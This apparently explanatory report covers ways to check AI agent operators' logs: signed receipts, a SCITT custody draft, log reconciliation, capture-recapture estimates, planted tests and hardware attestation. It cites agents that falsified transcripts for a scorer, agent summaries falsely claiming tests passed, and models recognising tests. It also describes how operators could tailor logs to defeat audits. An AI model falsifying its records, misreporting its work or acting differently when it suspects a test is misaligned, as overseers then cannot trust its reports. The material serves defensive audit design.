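Sello protects an agent's owner from its operator, but many companies run their own agents. In that case the receipts are encrypted to the party under suspicion, and a regulator cannot read them without the company's cooperation. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt to a regulator as well, but has not built this.

A regulator that had only the token could still count the receipts in the log and compare the total with the operator's count. But the operator would have to hand over every token, and it could withhold one. It would be safer for the token issuer to send the regulator a hash of each token on the day of issue. This works only if the issuer is independent of the operator, because an operator that issues its own tokens can put any encryption key in them and name any log.

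### Costs and confidentiality

Receipts take little computation and storage. On an ordinary laptop, creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request, so a day with 100,000 actions would produce about 47 megabytes of receipts. Figuera estimates that an owner could check all of them in about 32 seconds.

These figures exclude the network because the test used a mock log inside the same program. Figuera did not measure submission to a real log. A service could answer the agent first and publish the receipt afterwards so that a slow log would not delay the agent, but a crash between the two steps might lose the receipt.

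Confidentiality is harder because a second writer's record may contain the operator's business secrets and other people's personal data. A model provider that stores every call has the full text of the contract if the agent read it, while a mail gateway needs to record only the account, the recipient, the time and a hash of the attachment. Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields needed to reach a verdict, with limits on who can see them and for how long. But an investigator who thinks of a new question a year later may find that nobody kept the data needed to answer it.

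Encryption hides the contents of a Sello receipt but not its header. Anyone reading the log can see that the holder of some token made 300 requests to a particular email provider on a Tuesday night. Anyone who has the token can find all its receipts, and each service sees the token the agent uses to call it. If the agent used one token everywhere, its email provider could see how often the agent called its bank. A separate token for each service would prevent this, but the owner would have more tokens to keep track of.

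If the owner loses their private key, nobody can read the old receipts. If someone steals it, the thief can read all of them, because a public append-only log never deletes anything.

### One valid receipt and a complete set

If the log contains twenty receipts for the law firm's token and the log's keeper returns only ten, each of the ten still passes every check, and nothing in them shows that the other ten exist. Figuera says that Sello can verify a single receipt but cannot prove that a set is complete.

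This can happen even if the keeper is honest. Its search index may be missing some entries, or the owner may have searched the wrong log. The first version of Sello uses a public log called Rekor, which may not be searchable by token hash without extra software.

Figuera describes three remedies. The keeper could sign a statement that its answer is complete for a log of a given size, which would at least make it accountable for a false answer. Services could send each receipt to several independent logs, so that one dishonest keeper could not hide it. Or the owner could download the whole log and search it. At 467 bytes each, 100 million receipts take up about 47 gigabytes, which would be inconvenient for a small firm but easy for a regulator to handle.

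### Actions that leave no receipt

Even a complete set of receipts covers only actions that reached a participating service, so an empty log does not show that the agent did nothing. Deleting files on the operator's own machine produces no receipt. Sending an email directly to the recipient's mail server does not produce one either, because ordinary email carries no authorization token and the server would have no key with which to encrypt a receipt.

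The agents in the July attack used stolen Hugging Face credentials. If those had been Sello tokens, the receipts would have gone to the tokens' real owners. That might have warned them sooner, but anyone reviewing the agents' own tokens would not have learned what the agents had done with the stolen ones.

Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which chosen services issue a "heartbeat" receipt every few seconds, whether or not the agent has called them. A missing heartbeat would then be evidence that someone had interfered. Figuera acknowledges that an operator might still block the heartbeats. Even if they all arrived, they would show only that those services were working, not what the agent did elsewhere.

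A service that cooperates with the operator can sign a false receipt or not issue one. Sello assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest during the period in question. Figuera defends against collusion by comparing receipts from several services, since a genuine action that involved a bank and an airline should have produced receipts from both. This does not protect against collusion when an action involves only one service, as sending an email often does.

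A dishonest service could also issue a second receipt for an action that happened once. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they match in service, token, action, both hashes and time to the nearest second. A service can avoid a match by changing the time on the second receipt. The rule could also count two real, identical actions in the same second as one, so a count of receipts can be too high or too low.

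Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and says that services have no reason to take part. This is the most important limit at present. A signed receipt could be used against the service that issued it, for example if the service accepted a request that it should have refused.

Figuera offers three possible incentives for services to issue receipts. Payment systems could pay only services that issue them, but an agent that leaks a file usually isn't buying anything. Services that issue receipts might be able to charge more, if customers cared enough about them. A legal mandate looks the most promising, but the European logging duties that Figuera cites concern AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. A mandate for receipts would have to cover other companies, including email providers and banks.

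### The SCITT draft for AI agents

A second proposal, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), avoids the need to recruit every service. The operator still writes the record, but an independent *evidence custodian* holds it. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF framework for putting signed statements in transparency logs. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines SCITT for statements that each have a single issuer. In Emirdag's profile, that issuer is the operator.

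The first version of the draft, from April 2026, requires exactly one record for every *material action*. These include transfers of money, changes to contracts, access to regulated data, decisions that materially affect a person, and changes to outside systems that are hard to undo. The operator numbers each record, links it to the previous one with a hash, signs it and sends it to the custodian. The custodian checks the number and the link, adds the record to a chain that allows no deletions, and returns a signed acknowledgement. Unlike a Sello receipt, the acknowledgement is evidence that a record arrived, not that the action took place.

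Gaps in the numbering are meant to reveal omissions. If the operator sends records 1, 2 and 4, record 4 fails the check. But, as with any counter, an email that never got a number leaves no gap. The draft also allows the custodian to number records as they arrive, in which case a record that the operator never sends leaves no gap either. Each agent has its own chain, and the operator assigns the agents' identifiers, so the operator could also run an agent that the custodian does not know about.

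Emirdag goes further, claiming that a gap in the numbering or an odd timestamp is evidence of suppression even if an intruder controls the software that captures the actions. That is true only if the missing action already had a number, or if hiding it disturbed the timestamps of other records.

The time rules also set no limit on how long after an action the operator can capture it. The operator must submit the record within 300 seconds of capture, but the operator supplies the times of both the action and the capture. A reader should instead rely on the custodian's own time of admission.

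The draft does stop the operator from changing or removing a record after the custodian has accepted it. Emirdag says that this guarantee is void if one organisation is both operator and custodian, and that the two could falsify anything if they colluded. Msebenzi (2026), in *The evidence.\* Family*, another draft format for records that the operator signs, warns more openly that such records are not neutral third-party attestation. The format forbids operators from describing a record as attested by a third party merely because they anchored it in a public log. The same caution applies to a record that a custodian holds.

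The custodian can check the chain without reading the records, which helps keep them confidential. For payments and regulated data, the operator must also replace each sensitive value with its hash before signing. The draft does not require a random value in that hash, so the hash does little to hide a name or account number that someone could guess. Emirdag also notes that the visible parts of the chain reveal when and how often an agent acts.

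The draft has little official standing because it is an individual's proposal that the SCITT working group has not adopted. Emirdag posted a second version on 12 October 2026. In late November, the group's IETF page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, listed the draft among 39 related documents, more than a dozen of which concern records of AI agents. The architecture the draft builds on became a proposed standard in June.

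Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, also has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to Emirdag's *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (2026), anyone may use the record format freely, but the company's system for keeping the records is proprietary. Independent custody can still be a good idea, but an operator should check that it could move its records to another custodian.

### A developer that tests its own model

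Suppose a frontier developer tests an unreleased model on the email task. It wrote the harness, serves the model from its own machines and runs a dummy mail server. Its security team runs the gateway, and its staff decide which runs are valid. The developer is operator, model provider, gateway and evaluator at once, so four of the six candidates in the table are the same company. The stranger doesn't exist, so there is no injured party either.

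Neither proposal solves this. The dummy mail server could issue perfect Sello receipts, but the developer would hold the signing key. Under the SCITT draft, an independent custodian could hold the developer's records, but it would receive only what the developer sent. It could prove that the developer had changed its account of a run, but not that the original account was false.

If the developer rents its machines, the cloud host has an independent record of how long they ran. Suppose the developer registers 200 runs of half an hour each, which should take 100 machine-hours, and the host's record shows 250. The other 150 hours would be enough for 300 unregistered runs. The developer could equally have used them for unrelated work, so the discrepancy gives an auditor a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that there were unregistered runs. If the developer owns its data centre, there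 is no cloud host to keep such a record.

A useful outside record would require running part of the test outside the company. An outside evaluator could run the mail server and hold its keys, issuing a new token for each test run. If the server recorded seven emails to strangers and the developer reported only one, the evaluator would still have a record of the other six, even if the developer declared those runs invalid. The evaluator would see the requests that reached its server but would not need the model's weights or its written reasoning.

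The developer still controls the harness, which could intercept an email, indicate to the model that it had been sent, and never contact the outside server. The server's record would then show no problems.

Having the evaluator run the harness and the sandbox prevents the interception. The developer would then supply only the model's replies, and the evaluator would record every action that followed from them. Outside firms already run some tests for developers. Irregular was running the test in which a Meta model breached another company, and Meta blamed Irregular's configuration, so an outside environment needs to be isolated at least as carefully as the developer's own. The developer would also have to let the evaluator see everything an unreleased model writes during the test, which it may be reluctant to do.

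The developer could still rehearse in private, since it can build its own copy of the environment. The evaluator would also have to take the developer's word that the model answering its requests was the one the developer planned to release. A developer that wanted a low count could connect a more cautious model for the test, and the evaluator would then have a complete and accurate record of the wrong model.

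## How are two logs reconciled, and how many unsafe actions did both miss?

An outside record exposes an omission only if someone compares it with the operator's log. Auditors call this comparison *reconciliation*. They match two records of the same events to find which events are missing from each. Suppose an auditor has two lists of the emails with attachments that an agent sent outside a company in March. The operator's harness produced one, and an outside firm that runs the mail gateway produced the other.

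Comparing the two logs' totals would not be enough, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) describes an earlier study of tuberculosis deaths in Norway, where two national registers had similar totals. Judged against the tuberculosis register, the mortality register had under-reported a third of the deaths and over-reported a third.

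### Matching the entries

The auditor first decides which actions and which period the comparison covers. Each list should run a few minutes past both ends of March, because an email the agent sends just before midnight on the 31st may reach the gateway in April. The operator's list also has to cover every place where the agent's actions could be logged. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, explains that scheduled jobs can write to separate session files and that the agent can hand work to subagents with their own sessions. If the auditor collected only the main transcript, the actions logged elsewhere would look like omissions.

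An agent's own summary of its work is no substitute for the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared such summaries with session logs and found an aggregate omission rate of 0.906. Summaries normally leave out detail, but some of these also made claims that the logs did not support. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although its log showed only searches through the test files.

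Next, the auditor converts both lists to use the same time zone, address format and hash function for attachments. Each recipient needs a separate row, because an email to three strangers may appear as one tool call in the operator's log but three deliveries in the gateway's.

Two records are easiest to match when they share an identifier. In Zhao's worked example, entry tx-19 in the agent's log is timestamped 10:02:14, and the gateway recorded the delivery one second later with the same recipient and attachment hash. OpenClaw's logs contain identifiers for each run and each tool call, which can be used to match records within one machine. The gateway can record an identifier only if the harness sends it with the email. The auditor should still compare the recipient and the attachment, because an operator could give two emails the same identifier to make the second look like a duplicate.

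Without an identifier, the auditor has to match entries by recipient, attachment hash and time, which is impossible if the log lacks those details.

Clocks on different machines also disagree. The auditor can measure the difference from entries that share an identifier, correct for it, and then match the remaining entries within a margin of perhaps a few seconds. A wider margin finds more true matches but also pairs more unrelated events. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden*, treated two reports about the same worker as one injury if the dates were within seven days of each other, and acknowledge that some pairs may have been different injuries. Matching each entry only once prevents a single logged email from accounting for two deliveries.

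The auditor then looks up every gateway entry in the operator's log to find omitted entries, and every entry in the operator's log in the gateway's record to find invented ones. Each email falls into one of five groups.

| Result | In the email example | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Both records show the same recipient, attachment and time | Both recorded the email, though its safety label may still be wrong |
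| Operator only | The log lists an email that the gateway never saw | A failed delivery, a route around the gateway, or an invented entry |
| Outside only | The gateway delivered an email that is missing from the log | A deliberate omission, a software fault, or an agent acting outside its harness |
| Conflicting | The log names a colleague and the gateway names a stranger | A false entry, or a mail rule that redirected the message |
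| Unresolved | A field is missing, or two entries match equally well | The auditor needs another record |

Retries can put honest entries in the wrong group. If the mail service is slow to answer, the harness may send the email again. One logged action may then produce two deliveries, or three logged attempts may produce only one. The harness should therefore record retries as numbered attempts under a single action, and the auditor has to decide beforehand whether to count actions or deliveries.

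Emails missing from the operator's log also belong in the unresolved group if they were sent from an account that people share with the agent. A dishonest operator could claim that a person sent any of them, so a large unresolved group should count against the operator's claim that its log is complete.

The two sides may also disagree about what is unsafe. All four Norwegian registers that Gjertsen and colleagues compared used the term "occupational accident", but the mortality register excluded homicides, and the welfare agency's register accepted some suicides. If an auditor starts with two lists of *unsafe* actions, a difference in definitions looks like an omission. Matching all the emails first and then applying one version of the safety rule to both lists is better. This also exposes emails that the operator logged accurately but labelled safe.

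### The false-alarm problem

Suppose the agents take a million actions in a month and the operator omits 20 of them. The matching program finds all 20, but it also reports a false mismatch for 0.1% of the actions:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

The auditor has about 1,020 alarms, and fewer than 2% of them are real. At ten minutes each, investigating them all would take 170 hours. Investigating a random 100 would take less than 17 hours, but would have about a one in eight chance of missing all 20 omissions.

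It is also hard to show that a program's error rate is as low as 0.1%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require the program to process about 3,000 clean records without a false alarm. Dai and colleagues' best test of their checks included 84 clean records.

Many false alarms probably share a cause, such as one machine with a bad clock, so the auditor should group the alarms before investigating them individually. If correcting a few common faults reduces the false mismatch rate to 0.001%, only about ten false alarms remain. But if the auditor ignores certain mismatches instead of correcting their cause, the operator can hide omissions among them. For example, it could run its riskiest work on the machine with the bad clock and leave those actions out of its log.

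The auditor could instead check only the most consequential actions. If 10,000 of the million actions are emails with attachments, a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms. This is probably the most practical choice for a small team, although it cannot find omissions among the other 990,000 actions.

### Estimating what both logs missed

Reconciling the two logs finds actions that appear in only one. *Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between the logs to estimate how many actions are missing from both. Gjertsen and colleagues trace the method to the 1890s, when the Dane Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used it to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord.

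Let N be the true number of unsafe actions. The operator's log contains n₁ of them, the outside log contains n₂, and m are in both. The operator has therefore recorded a share n₁/N of all unsafe actions. If the two logs are independent, the operator should have recorded about the same share of the actions in the outside log:

m/n₂ = n₁/N, so N = n₁n₂/m

Suppose the operator's log contains 60 unsafe actions, the outside log contains 50, and 40 are in both. Then

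N = 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

The two logs together contain 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different actions, so about five are in neither. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. Its standard error is about three, so a 95% range for the number in neither log runs from none to about 11. Matching errors add to the uncertainty. If the auditor failed to match two of the 40 shared actions, N would rise to 79, and the estimated number in neither log would rise from five to seven.

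Gjertsen and colleagues could check the method against further records. Norwegian employers must notify the labour inspectorate when an employee dies in an accident at work, so the inspectorate's register depends on reports from the party that may be at fault. It contained 171 such deaths for 2000 to 2003, within the limits the researchers had set. The mortality register contained 141, and 98 were in both, which gives

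N = 171 × 141 ÷ 98 ≈ 246

The two registers contained 214 different deaths, and the formula implied that another 32 were missing from both. The researchers then searched a register of public compensation and one kept by insurers, and found exactly 32 more. The exact match was partly luck, because the 95% range for total deaths was 216 to 279, and pairing the inspectorate's register with the public compensation register gave a total of 265.

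Reporting systems can miss far more than this. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* applied the technique to drug-induced kidney injuries in France. The national database of reported drug reactions contained only 6.1% of the estimated cases, while a group of patients assessed by the researchers contained 75%. An outside log that relies on people to report unsafe actions could be just as incomplete, so a gateway that records every email automatically is a better source.

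### When the two logs are not independent

The formula assumes that appearing in one log makes an action no more or less likely to appear in the other. It also assumes that every action has the same chance of being recorded. If actions in one log are more likely to be in the other, m is too large and the estimate is too low.

Two US lists of killings by police show how much this can matter. Banks, Couzens and Planty (2015), in *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, compared a Bureau of Justice Statistics list of 3,620 such deaths with an FBI list of 3,385. They estimated a total of at least 7,427, of which 28% were on neither list. But some state officials who compiled the Bureau's list used the same reporting channels as the FBI. The researchers adjusted for this and other problems, and gave an upper estimate of 9,937, assuming that police agencies that sent no reports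 had as many deaths as the others.

Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, argued that the lower estimate was still too low. In 26 states, officials had found deaths for the Bureau's list only through the media, and a killing that attracted press coverage was probably more likely to be on the FBI's list too. Lum and Ball could not measure this dependence from two lists alone, so they estimated it from lists of killings in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria. Their total of about 10,000 is close to Banks and colleagues' upper estimate, but the two calculations correct for different problems, so neither confirms the other.

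Severity can create the same bias. Kreshpaj and colleagues compared an official register of injuries that Swedish employers must report with claims that workers made directly to an insurer. They estimated that 18.1% of injuries without hospital or specialist care were missing from both sources, compared with only 3.4% of those that put the worker in hospital. (They report that both sources missed 13,522 injuries in total, but applying the formula to their counts gives about 16,060, which fits their percentages better.) Unsafe AI actions probably follow a similar pattern, since serious leaks attract more attention than minor ones. An auditor can reduce the bias by making a separate estimate for each level of severity and adding the results.

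Public databases of AI incidents would be a poor second list. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that they depend on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. An operator will usually have to admit an incident that has been in the news, so the database would overlap heavily with the operator's log, and the estimate of unsafe actions missing from both would be too low.

The formula also covers only actions that both logs could have recorded. The 75 in the example is therefore an estimate of unsafe emails and does not count files that the agent deleted on the operator's own machine.

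Random gaps do much less harm. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases. If the operator's log in the email example contained a random fifth of the 60 unsafe actions, it would have 12, and about eight of those would also be in the outside log. The estimate would still be 12 × 50 ÷ 8 = 75, but its standard error would rise from three to about 14.

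### How an operator can defeat the estimate

An operator that knows what the outsider can see doesn't have to leave random gaps. Suppose there really were 75 unsafe emails and 50 went through the outside gateway. The operator logs exactly those 50 and omits the other 25. Now n₁, n₂ and m are all 50:

N = 50 × 50 ÷ 50 = 50

The estimate leaves out the other 25, yet it looks better than one from an honest log because the two logs agree perfectly. More generally, if the operator logs everything the outsider sees, m equals n₂ and the formula returns the operator's own count. If the operator also logged five of the hidden emails, the estimate would be 55. An auditor would therefore see perfect agreement whether the operator's log was complete or had been tailored to the gateway.

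A third list lets analysts estimate how strongly the lists depend on one another, as Lum and Ball explain. It helps only if the operator did not anticipate it, because an operator who knows what is on both outside lists can log everything on either of them. In a recent example from *Deviant Machines*, a dataset from an outside group, Transluce, moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

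The auditor can also make its coverage unpredictable. Suppose the agent sends email through 30 outside services, and the auditor privately arranges to get records from 20 chosen at random. The operator must give the auditor a checkpoint of its log before learning which 20. If the operator has omitted 25 of the 75 unsafe emails, the auditor's records should contain about 50 unsafe emails, and about 33 of those should be in the operator's log. The estimate is again 50 × 50 ÷ 33, or about 75. The auditor could also ask about the roughly 17 emails missing from the operator's log, which would be harder to explain away than a statistical estimate.

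### Planted events

An auditor can also cause some unsafe actions itself and check whether the operator reports them. In the email example, the auditor could pose as a client and send the agent a document asking it to forward a dummy confidential file to an address the auditor controls. If the file arrives, the auditor has its own proof that an unsafe action took place. The operator's log should contain the email, the operator's reviewer should label it unsafe, and the operator's count should include it. The auditor would subtract these *plants* from the count afterwards.

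Suppose the operator omits a fraction q of unsafe actions and cannot tell plants from real ones. Each plant then has a probability of 1 − q of appearing in the report. The probability that all s plants appear, and so give the auditor no warning, is

(1 − q)ˢ

If the operator omits each unsafe action, planted or real, with probability q, the chance that it reports all n planted actions is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching an omission, the auditor needs this to be at most 0.05. If the operator omits 10% of unsafe actions, 29 planted actions are enough, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. If it omits 1%, the auditor needs 299. The number needed is approximately 3 ÷ q.

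Gross under-reporting is much easier to catch than occasional omissions. An operator that reports only one in seven unsafe actions would pass a test with two random plants about 2% of the time. But an operator that omits 5% would pass a test with 29 plants 23% of the time, so the auditor can't rule out that omission rate even if all 29 appear in the report.

Only completed actions count as plants. If the agent forwards the dummy file one time in ten, the auditor needs about 290 attempts to get 29 plants and about 3,000 to get 299. That many similar requests from new clients may well attract attention.

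If the operator can recognise every plant, it can report them all and omit as many real actions as it likes. Recognising only some of them also weakens the test. If the operator recognises a fraction r of the plants and always reports those, the chance of omitting any one plant falls from q to (1 − r)q. When r is 80% and q is 10%, that chance is 2%, and the auditor needs 149 plants instead of 29. The operator might recognise a plant from something as simple as an email address that appears in no earlier correspondence.

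### Models that recognise tests

The agent may recognise the plant even if the operator doesn't. If it then refuses to forward the file, the auditor learns nothing about the log because there was no unsafe action to record. An agent that falsifies its own records could also leave them intact when it suspects a test. But the agents in the July attack falsified transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them, so falsification may also be more common in tests than in ordinary use.

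In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real interactions, and asked questions such as whether the interaction came from a benchmark or ordinary use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each of the three closed-source families, the newest model scored highest.

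These results probably overstate how often an agent would detect a well-disguised plant. Many of the tests were short questions from published benchmarks, which look little like office work. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, and they treat the scores as an upper bound on what a model would detect unprompted. But a transcript's style also affected the results. All the models tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. If an auditor uses one model to write the plants and real clients' messages look different, the style alone could reveal the test.

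An agent's transcript does not reliably show whether the agent suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a UK AISI comparison of two successive Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six models. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models act on it.

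Real mistakes avoid the problem because neither the operator nor the agent can recognise them as tests. Suppose some of the strangers who received files complain to the auditor, who looks for those emails in the operator's log only after the operator has committed to it. If the operator omitted a third of its unsafe emails without knowing who would complain, seven complaints give about a 94% chance of catching it. The complaints have to reach the auditor and not the operator, which could otherwise add the missing entries before committing.

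## What does hardware attestation prove about a report?

Complaints, planted actions and outside records can expose a false log, but the operator still controls the program that writes it. An operator that secretly kept a copy of its signing key can rewrite the log from the first entry. A developer can also give outside testers a more cautious model than the one it plans to release. *Remote attestation*, in which a chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded, can make both deceptions much harder.

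Attestation relies on a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine. Unless the hardware is compromised, an administrator can start or stop the program but can't read its memory or change the program while it runs. Newer TEEs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, can hold a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which is enough to run an AI agent.

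### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose a regulator wants to check that the operator's machine is running an approved logging program.

1. While making the chip, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into it and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The operator loads the logging program into the TEE. Before the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the *measurement*, m.
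3. The regulator sends a *nonce*, N, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the measurement, the nonce and a short piece of data, d, that the program supplies. It uses the fused key or another key that the fused key vouches for. The signed statement is S = Sign(m, N, d).
5. The regulator checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, then looks for m in a list of approved measurements.

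If the operator had changed one line of the program, m would be different and the last check would fail.

Real machines load software in layers. Permanent code in the machine measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program measures the operating system before starting it, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *RFC 9334*, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation. A security chip can store these measurements in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. The register works like a log's hash chain, with software measurements in place of log entries, so a change in any measured layer changes the final value. Nothing measures the first layer, so the regulator has to trust the manufacturer's account of it.

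The nonce stops the operator from replaying a statement that the chip signed last month, before the operator replaced the program. It shows the regulator that the chip signed after receiving N, but not exactly when, and Birkholz and colleagues note that the machine's state could change immediately afterwards. They also note that many TEEs have no clock of their own. The operator may control the clock that such a TEE reads, so an attested log still needs outside timestamps.

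Attestation is quick enough to repeat before every test run. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a full attestation of a TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H200 GPU took about 1.18 seconds.

To make the list of approved measurements, somebody has to read the program's source code, build the program from it and compute the hash. If the operator supplies the list and nobody reads the code, a match shows only that the operator is running the program it chose.

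### A signing key that the administrator cannot use

The data d in step 4 connects attestation to the log. When the logging program starts, it generates a new key pair inside the TEE, keeps the secret key in protected memory, and supplies a hash of the public key as d. The chip's statement then ties that public key to that program. If the source code shows that the program never releases the secret key and signs only entries it has written itself, a valid signature means that the program wrote the entry.

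It is now hard for an administrator to sign a false entry. The administrator can't read the memory that holds the secret key. Changing the program changes the measurement, and a key generated elsewhere has no statement from the chip. The regulator needs to check the attestation only once for each key, and the program can then sign entries in the ordinary way.

A program that restarts loses its signing key. One solution is to store an encrypted copy of the key with a service that decrypts it only for the right program. AWS's key service can do this by comparing the measurement in a signed attestation with a value that the key's owner has set. The service encrypts its reply so that only the attested program can read it. But if the owner does not write a policy, AWS creates one that gives the owner's account full access. An operator that owns the account could then decrypt the signing key outside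 the TEE and forge entries. A regulator should inspect the policy as carefully as the program, and should be able to see any later change to it.

Protecting the signing key does not protect the stored log. *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (2018) describes a program in a TEE that signs each log record together with a hash of all earlier ones. The untrusted part of the machine stores the records, so a hostile administrator could erase them, a limitation noted in the paper. *PS-UIE* (2026) makes erasure visible by adding the hash of every record to a protected register, whose signed value works like a checkpoint.

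A chip can also attest a single action. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the chip signs a hash of the action's outcome together with a fresh nonce and the state of the machine, including a measurement of the model. In four test cases, the check accepted a genuine record, flagged a changed model measurement, and rejected both an old statement replayed under a new nonce and a forged outcome presented with a genuine statement. But the security chip was emulated in software, and the model measurement was a placeholder. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol's parts fit together, but provides little evidence about real hardware.

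Sokolov also notes that many deployments don't measure the model at all. A statement that covers only the harness and the operating system would stay valid even if the developer swapped in a more cautious model for a test.

### What a valid statement establishes

A valid statement proves that, at some moment after the regulator sent N, hardware with a key certified by this vendor had loaded software with measurement m, and that this software supplied d. It does not prove that the software works correctly, that its inputs were true, or that everything the agent did passed through it.

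The table applies this to the six missing actions from the email example, assuming that the harness is the approved program in the TEE and writes an entry before each action.

| Missing action | What attestation adds | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten action | The harness can't send an email without first logging it | An email sent by another route |
| Deleted action | The operator can't sign a shortened log | Loss of the whole log, or of its latest entries if no outsider has a checkpoint |
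| False entry | The administrator can't write one | A tool outside the TEE that tells the harness something untrue |
| Mislabelled action | Proof of which classifier labelled the action, if the TEE runs the classifier too | Whether the label is right |
| Discarded run | Nothing, unless the harness registers each run with an outsider | Whether the operator had a good reason to discard it |
| Unconnected machine | Nothing | Everything that happened on it |

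*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) shows how large the gap for mislabelled actions can be. Jin, Duan and colleagues put a *guardrail*, a filter that checks an agent's inputs and outputs, into a TEE with a program that passes messages to and from the agent. Each reply comes with a signed statement that the guardrail ran. In simulated attacks, users could detect a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 attempts and a changed reply in all 100.

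But one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues tested recognised only 54% of unsafe content. If a classifier did equally badly on the seven unsafe emails, it would label about four of them unsafe, and the operator could publish that count with a valid attestation. Jin and colleagues also warn that a dishonest developer can study a published guardrail and find ways to get harmful output past it. A dishonest operator could study an open-source logging program in the same way, but keeping the source secret would be worse, because nobody could then tell what code the measurement represented.

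Their design keeps the agent private and leaves it out of the measurement. If such an agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so the researchers suggest letting developers add only text instructions, not code. Protecting one part of an agent also does not automatically protect the rest. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out that an agent's memory service, tools and messages to other agents may all be outside the TEE that protects its model.

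### Logging every request before it leaves

The most complete attempt to deal with actions that are never logged comes from privacy research. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system that runs an agent in a TEE and lets nothing derived from a user's data leave until a log has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. CORDE is meant to let users see what an agent disclosed about them, but an unsafe-action log for the email agent needs almost the same record.

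Before the agent calls an outside service, its program sends an entry containing the request to a ledger in a separate TEE. The program sends the request, exactly as recorded, only after the ledger confirms the entry. In run 212, the stranger would therefore have appeared in the log before the email left.

CORDE's ledger numbers each user's entries. When a user asks for the log, the ledger signs the user's nonce and the latest number, n, and the user checks that every entry from 1 to n is there. The operator stores the entries and can lose them, but it can't present a shorter log as complete. CORDE also prevents the operator from keeping one ledger for the agent and showing users another. The agent's program is tied to one ledger's public key, and users check the log's signatures with that key.

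Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on 723 tasks that required frequent calls to outside services. Each log entry took about 43 milliseconds, which made the average task 0.44% slower. The services recorded 13,402 requests, and every one matched an entry in the log. Checking a log against records kept separately gives better evidence that the log is complete than any attestation does. But in this test the researchers controlled both sets of records, and nobody was trying to get around the log.

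CORDE relies on a good deal of trusted code. A tool checked the agent's program and its libraries for any way to send data out without a log entry. The researchers exempted the software that runs the model and the functions that make the outside calls, so someone has to review those by hand. The log also records only what leaves the TEE. CORDE doesn't require an entry if the agent deletes its user's files inside the TEE, so a log of unsafe actions would need a wider rule. The ledger keeps its keys in protected memory on several machines. If too many of them fail at once, nobody can verify the old log again, and users may be unable to tell an accident from a cover-up.

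### Attestable Audits

A regulator that can run the test itself has less need for a log, but the developer may refuse to hand over its model, and the regulator may refuse to reveal its test questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each party encrypt its material and send it to a trusted execution environment (TEE) that neither can see inside.

The protocol has three steps. In the first, which is optional, a TEE makes a smaller version of the model by storing its numbers less precisely (*quantisation*) and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. In the second, the developer loads the model into a fresh TEE and the auditor loads the test program and questions. The TEE runs the test and publishes the result in a transparency log, with a statement tying it to the hashes of the model and the test. In the third, a user talks to the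 model in another TEE, which starts only if the model's hash matches the published one. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score.

This would reveal a swapped model, because a more cautious substitute would have a different hash. The auditor also has to supply its questions for every run, so the developer can't practice on them in private.

Everyone involved has to trust the hardware vendor, which in the prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several vendors' hardware so that each reader can choose which vendor to trust, but a flaw in any one of the TEEs could then leak the model or the questions. Their threat model excludes attacks that only block messages, so whoever runs the machine could cut the connection before a bad result got out. An auditor should therefore treat a run without a result as a warning.

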